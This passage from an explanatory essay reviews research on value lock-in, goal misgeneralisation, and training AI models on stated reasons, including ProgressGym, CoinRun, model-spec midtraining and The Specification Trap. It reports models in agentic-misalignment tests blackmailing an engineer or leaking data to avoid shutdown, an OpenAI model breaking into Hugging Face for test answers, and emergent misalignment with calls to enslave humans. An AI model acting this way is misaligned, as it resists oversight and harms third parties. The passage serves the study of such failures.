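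Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. A hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, each started with an opinion taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline will benefit the young. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read all their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, opinions that began in two opposing clusters ended up in one. This shows how a loop might produce lock-in, but people's opinions are harder to change than those of models told to trust an authority.

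Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' messages. Over about a year, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They could test three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and the trend turned downwards at each. The researchers interpret these downturns as a sign of the loop, because the newer versions were trained on newer human data.

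The evidence is only suggestive. A new version may attract different tasks, which would change what people write about without changing what they believe. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. People who discuss fewer ideas may also still be willing to change their minds, so less variety doesn't necessarily mean lock-in.

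### Could a system predict moral change?

An AI that could anticipate considered changes of values might be less likely to hold people to views they will later reject. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this ability, from texts written between 1221 and 2022, including books, newspapers and legal documents. For each of nine centuries, they trained a smaller and a larger version of the language model Llama 3 on that century's texts, producing 18 models to represent the people of those times. They asked the models thousands of moral questions and summarised the answers as scores on 19 dimensions of value.

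In the first test, a system has to keep up with people's values as they change from century to century. In another, it sees the values of each century in turn and tries to match those of later ones. PG-Coevolve, the test closest to the surgeon's problem, also lets the system influence the simulated people. It learns from them, and its answers then become part of their training. The researchers compare the simulated people's resulting values with those of later centuries to see whether the system has moved people towards them or held them back.

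The tests are useful for studying moral change over a period that no survey covers. But they treat a system as helping people progress if it brings them closer to what people later believed. Some past changes were for the worse, such as the spread of gender norms from plough farming, and a system could earn credit for predicting such a change or even speeding it up. As with E in the model of assistants, the tests take the direction of change as given.

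Llama 3 was trained on modern text before medieval text, so the thirteenth-century model may carry traces of values nobody held at the time. The surviving texts also come from the small part of the population that could write. And nine centuries give a system at most eight changes to learn from, which is very few for predicting the next one.

### Finding the cause

No known test can by itself separate noise, influence and considered change, but the surgeon's hospital could investigate each of them. It can estimate noise by showing the surgeon the same patients twice in one session with the details reordered, as Keswani and colleagues did. If her answers differ no more between last year and this year than they do within one session, her values may not have changed.

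To measure the system's influence, the hospital needs a comparison with surgeons who haven't seen its rankings. It could hide the rankings from some surgeons, chosen at random, and check whether their judgements also shift towards waiting time. Qiu and colleagues suggest similar experiments for chatbots. AI companies could randomise what users see, or outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. Such an experiment estimates the system's average effect, which may differ from its effect on a particular surgeon. It also gets harder as the technology spreads, because even surgeons who have never seen the rankings may have learned from colleagues who have.

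If the change is more than noise, the hospital can ask the surgeon to judge last year's cases again. If she stands by her old decisions, she may only be responding to new circumstances, such as longer waiting times. Her reasons are also evidence, but people sometimes make up reasons afterwards, and hers may have come from the system. The hospital could tell her that surgeons who saw the rankings moved in the same direction, show her the best case for her old view, and ask again after a few weeks. If she still holds her new view, that is fairly good evidence that she has considered it, even if the system prompted the change.

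Until then, the system should keep both the old and new judgements, with their dates, so that people can later check whether the change was a mistake. It can rank a patient as usual if the two sets agree about that patient, and otherwise show the surgeon both rankings and let her decide.

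## Do today's AI systems carry values into unfamiliar situations?

The hospital's system can hand a doubtful case back to the surgeon only if it detects that the case is doubtful. Most AI systems learn their goals from training data, and their behaviour may look right until they are used in a situation that the data didn't cover. Researchers study this by training a system in one setting and testing it in another. They started with simple video games and now mostly use language models.

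### Agents that ran past the coin

In the game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end of the level.

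This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, just as counting red objects and counting cubes had given the same totals for the sorting machine. Going right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues think this kind of failure may be more dangerous than a loss of skill, because a capable agent pursuing the wrong goal can do much more harm than a clumsy one.

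They found the same thing in other games. One agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape, so the choice was wrong only if the designers had meant shape. Another agent needed keys to open chests, but was rewarded only for opening the chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. In Sotala's terms, the keys had started as an instrumental value, and the agent kept pursuing them after most had become useless.

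More varied training helps a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which replicated the CoinRun result, reports that agents learned to find the coin anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth. But this works only if designers have already thought of moving the coin.

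### Finding the rival goals

A system could instead look for the rival goals itself and then ask which one people meant. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Lee, Yao and Finn developed one such method, DivDis. Suppose every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could learn to recognise either the animals or the backgrounds. DivDis trains several classifiers together to label these photographs correctly. It also gives them unlabelled photographs, which might include a cow on sand, and penalises them for making related predictions about these new photographs. One classifier should therefore learn to recognise the animals and another the backgrounds. A person then labels a few of the new photographs, and the system keeps the classifier that best matches those labels. Lee, Yao and Finn reported substantially better results than other methods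 on highly ambiguous data.

Stuart Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, worked on the same problem. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation* introduces HappyFaces, a set of images in which every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". A program trained on these images could learn to classify them by expression or by text. To pass the test, it has to produce both classifiers. It can then refer an image where the face and the word disagree to a person.

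On AXRP, Armstrong explained why the program also needs unlabelled images. In his simpler example, each picture shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. A person sees two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a computer could classify the pictures by any curve in either digit. If the new pictures show a zero above a one, the program should distinguish the upper digit from the lower. If they combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, it needs to make a different distinction. The program can therefore learn which features vary separately only by seeing some pictures in which they do. This limits a value learner, which may have to act on the first such case it meets.

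In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied Aligned AI's own algorithm, ACE, to the coin problem. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, where it received no reward. It formed two hypotheses about its goal, in effect reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin, and showed a person a picture of success under each. The person picked the coin, and the agent then practised on the new levels using its own estimate of the reward. A more cautious version pursued the average of the two goals without asking anyone.

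| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right with random jumps and ignores the coin | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE without human feedback | 65.42% |
| ACE after the person's choice | 71.70% |

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it more than half the time, so the first row is the useful baseline. ACE closed about 36 percent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and the standard agent closed about 8 percent. This is a clear improvement, but ACE still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge is too strong. ACE also practised on the new kind of level, and the standard agent did not. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check the company's account of it. The person who chose between the pictures already knew the answer, unlike the voters in Ana's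 town.

Armstrong and colleagues called success in one test environment "a good start". Three years later, *Value generalisation 2* still calls the general problem unsolved and argues that engineers patch each failure without removing the cause. Its author hopes to sell AI systems that generalise values, and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

### Examples, rules and reasons

A language model starts with an advantage over the CoinRun agents because it is trained on a vast amount of human writing, including many discussions of what values are for. Its developers then fine-tune it, often on sample conversations in which an assistant behaves as they want. These samples have the same weakness as the coins, since they may fit several different principles.

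Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgement to imposing strict rules, because rules often miss situations their writers didn't foresee, and following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. It grants that rules are more predictable and harder to talk a model out of. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties, and tries to explain its rules. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given the wording, the explanations and Anthropic's broader intentions, much as a judge might interpret a statute by its purpose.

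This policy assumes that a model trained on the reasons will generalise better. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in a controlled experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on different sets of artificial documents, then fine-tuned both on identical statements of taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents explained the preferences by a concern for affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. The copy trained on the affordability documents then favoured cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions.

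This is the best direct evidence that when the same examples could be extended in several ways, stated reasons can determine which one a model follows. It also shows how much power the writer of the reasons has, because the models generalised from both explanations even though nothing about cream cheese made either one correct. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents had to explain the behaviour as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

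Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with adding more detailed ones. They wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules and trained models on each version. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. They then put the models through tests of *agentic misalignment*, in which an AI agent at a company learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data.

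Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour. They differed more in how often the models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify a harmful act:

| Version of the document | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

In one such reinterpretation, according to The Decoder, the model treated its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule was meant to prevent. This is a mistaken purposive interpretation, and such mistakes became rarer when the document explained the actual purpose. Subrules also helped, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer has to choose between explaining the purpose and adding subrules.

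### Reasons in Claude's training

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes similar work at Anthropic on its own models. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then produced new transcripts using extra instructions that encouraged the AI to discuss its values while resisting. Training on the best of these reduced the rate to about 3 percent.

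A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI faced no temptation produced the same improvement. In these, a user asked for advice about an ethical problem, such as whether to get around some form of oversight to achieve a reasonable goal, and the AI gave a thoughtful answer in line with the constitution. These conversations looked much less like the tests, so the result is better evidence that the model had learned something general.

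This comparison isolates the effect of the reasons less well than the cheese experiment does, because the better transcripts may have differed in other ways too. In the advice conversations, an earlier Claude model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, which may have improved the answers in several ways at once. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19 percent. The two studies also aren't independent, since Kutasov and two colleagues worked on both.

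### How far and how long the effect lasts

OpenAI researchers got less encouraging results in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026. They trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action and another on the same number about AIs that chose the wrong one. Both models then had the usual training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The documents affected the models' answers to multiple-choice questions about similar stories, but in realistic conversations the two models mostly behaved alike. In tests of AI agents, neither differed reliably from a model trained on neither set of documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on stories of AIs choosing wrongly did better than the other.

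These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to. OpenAI's models were trained on stories about AIs in general and then had no safety training. Li and colleagues' models were trained on documents about the values their own fine-tuning would later demonstrate, and even then, the documents alone had much less effect than the documents and fine-tuning combined. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a post about a similar attempt with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, also attributes the traits' robustness in new settings to training on conversations.

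It is uncertain whether the effect survives further training. Kutasov and colleagues found that it lasted through reinforcement learning, but their exercises rewarded harmless behaviour. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used documents to teach a model a value, then trained it on unrelated instructions. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples. A value that fades during unrelated training is unlikely to guide a model in unfamiliar situations. Li and colleagues haven't tested whether their method's effect survives reinforcement learning.

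Models can also carry good behaviour into new situations without documents that explain it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's own models in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations that tested fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in twelve fields such as law and engineering. One model spent 5 percent of its training on these conversations and earned rewards for showing the traits. It outscored a model given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

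In a stricter version, all the special conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on coding tasks. This is good evidence that a model can carry a trait from one field to another. It is weaker evidence about reasons, because the model was rewarded using detailed criteria for a good answer, and those criteria may have taught it something about why the answer was good.

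### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Jagadeesh and colleagues were trying to produce a beneficial version of an effect that researchers had first found in a harmful form. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes and not mention them to the user. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. When they changed the training requests so that the user had an innocent reason for wanting insecure code, a computer security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear, even though the code was just as insecure.

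In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned on outdated bird names answered questions about other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century. For instance, it named the electric telegraph as an important recent invention. The training data were consistent with both a narrow rule about birds and the hypothesis that a person from the nineteenth century was speaking, and the model generalised in line with the second.

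A developer can therefore change many of a model's attitudes while trying to change one habit. A hospital that fine-tuned an assistant on old surgical records to teach it the terminology might also teach it old attitudes to patients, which would be the machine equivalent of value drift. Qureshi (2026) summarises an 80,000 Hours interview about the problem with Owain Evans, who worked on both studies. According to that summary, stronger models are more vulnerable than weaker ones, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

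### Cases that nobody has met

Blackmail, deception and careless medical advice are familiar wrongs. Testing a model on them in settings unlike its training data shows whether it still avoids them, but not whether it could work out what equality would require if people could copy themselves. Even OpenAI's test of concern for human well-being, which uses difficult trade-offs in twelve fields, mostly measures how a model balances things that people already know they value.

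*Value generalisation 2* divides the harder task into three steps: noticing that a situation is unfamiliar, working out which of its features matter, and weighing them. The post describes language models as good at the weighing but poor at the earlier steps. Its example draws on a story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes responds by holding up a plucked chicken. The prompt given to the model Claude Fable 5 described Diogenes gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human. It noticed the likeness to the story and suggested that a chicken would make a better example, but it never raised the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

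A single prompt is weak evidence, and the word "fellow" suggests a person. One reader objected that Diogenes' audience could see the bird, whereas the model had only a few words. A human reader might well have made the same mistake. Still, the danger is real, because whoever describes a new case to an AI chooses which features to mention, and that choice may determine the AI's verdict, as it could for Ana's copies.

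Models trained only on old text could provide another test. The ProgressGym models were trained on modern text before medieval text, so they can't show how someone without later knowledge would extend an old value. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne have begun to train models from scratch only on old writing, with cutoff dates such as 1913. One could take a model whose texts stop before the aeroplane, explain what an aeroplane is, and ask it to decide the Causbys' case. If it gave the farmers a remedy against bombers at 83 feet but not against airliners at 10,000 feet, for reasons like those in the old flour mill case, that would be fairly good evidence that it could reapply a value to an invention absent from its training data. A different answer would be harder to interpret, because the old sources also support the view that a landowner controls the whole column of air above the land.

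### Judging and acting

A model that predicts people's judgements perfectly may still not act on them. *Value generalisation 2* argues that larger and more capable models could work out the values we would want them to have and still follow completely different ones. The CoinRun agents showed a simple form of this problem when they kept their skill in new levels but not their intended goal.

Kutasov and colleagues describe a test in which a language model that was about to be shut down had found out about an engineer's affair. The model recognised that using this information could be considered blackmail, but decided to use it anyway to protect its assigned goal. After training on the advice conversations, the model considered blackmail again, but rejected it and accepted the shutdown as a legitimate decision by the company.

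The researchers also tested whether models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled its contents better gave better answers to open questions and committed blackmail less often, so the knowledge did seem to affect behaviour. But models still answered "What does Claude think?" differently from "What do you think?", and even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, did so. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI some other name. A model may therefore fail to apply what it has learned about the values of a character called Claude when the situation doesn't evoke that character.

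According to a comment on *Value generalisation 2*, an OpenAI model failed much more seriously when it broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a test task. If this is true, the model pursued success on the test at the expense of people who had no part in it. Yet such models would very probably say, if asked, that breaking into a company's computers is wrong.

Anthropic's constitution deliberately allows Claude to reach unusual moral conclusions in discussion, but sets a strong default towards conventional behaviour. This limits the damage if Claude extends a value badly to a new situation. It also means that people, rather than Claude, will have to change conventional behaviour when it becomes outdated.

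### Must a fixed set of values go out of date?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that no fixed statement of values can keep an AI aligned with people as it becomes more capable and independent. The argument starts from the *frame problem*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 as the difficulty of working out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later broadened it into the problem of how a system can tell what is relevant. In Spizzirri's *extended frame problem*, an AI changes the world by operating in it, creating situations that its values don't fit.

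In his first two examples, the AI itself causes a concept to splinter. The first concept is transparency. Developers train a system to explain its reasoning clearly, but it later becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. Transparency could now mean a clear explanation or a faithful one, and the original training doesn't determine which. The second concept is consent. A system learns to ask for approval before it acts, but its users come to trust it so much that they approve things they would once have refused.

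Spizzirri combines this with two older arguments. David Hume held that facts about what people do can't establish what anyone ought to do, so a record of choices doesn't determine the right values. Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality and other basic values can't be measured on a single scale. Developers have partial answers to each difficulty, but Spizzirri thinks these answers undermine one another. For example, a system can keep liberty and equality as separate objectives, but that doesn't help if the system itself changes what liberty means.

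An obvious reply is that developers can encode the reasons for a value along with the value. If they wrote that they wanted transparency so that people could detect and correct the system's mistakes, a misleading explanation wouldn't serve that purpose, however clear it was. If they wanted consent so that people could run their own lives, approval wouldn't count if the system got it by making people dependent. Spizzirri says that these distinctions did not exist when the developers encoded the values, but courts have long set aside agreements obtained by abusing a position of trust, and people gave plausible but false explanations of their own conduct long before computers did. A language model's training data will include accounts of both.

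The reply also exposes a gap in his treatment of learning within a conversation. He dismisses such learning because it doesn't change a model's parameters and so can't lastingly revise its values. But a model that only has to reapply a value doesn't need to revise it. If someone explains how a clear explanation can now differ from a faithful one, a model could work out which of the two the old reason supports without changing its values. The experiments with stated reasons give some grounds for optimism that models can do this reliably, but none of them used a concept that had split in this way.

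Reasons can conflict or fail to settle a question, so developers could add a procedure for revision, such as consulting the people affected. Spizzirri answers that someone has to specify the procedure too, and that it can also go out of date. Ana's town supports his objection, because a referendum there works well only until someone can create 1,500 voters. Consultation is also much less informative if the AI has already shaped people's opinions. Even so, a procedure usually lasts longer than the decisions people make with it. Electoral rules have outlasted many laws, and most inventions don't make it unclear who may vote.

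He objects that each regular update only replaces one "dead snapshot" with a fresher one. This argument depends on how large the errors become between updates, and he concedes that frequent updates can keep them tolerable. He expects updating to fail as AI systems become able to exploit the errors faster than people can correct them. He may be right, but this prediction about speed doesn't follow from the values being fixed.

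Spizzirri cites as evidence the finding that models which behave well in ordinary conversation do worse when they act as agents. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much the same finding to gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat at the time of Claude 4. Claude Opus 4.5 later scored zero for harmful behaviour on those tests, although its developers had not made its values any more open in Spizzirri's sense. This result is evidence against treating the original failures as proof of a structural limit. But the developers admit that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other scenarios, and Spizzirri's claim is mainly about systems more capable than theirs.

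His alternative is an *open specification*, in which a system would keep forming its values through contact with people and with the consequences of its actions. It could revise its concepts as well as its goals. This would reduce the danger of value lock-in but increase the danger of drift, because the system might revise its concepts badly or under someone's manipulation. Spizzirri acknowledges that its values could diverge from people's in ways that are hard to detect. He also accepts that the rules for supervising such a system would be a specification that could go out of date, and he leaves that problem to later papers.
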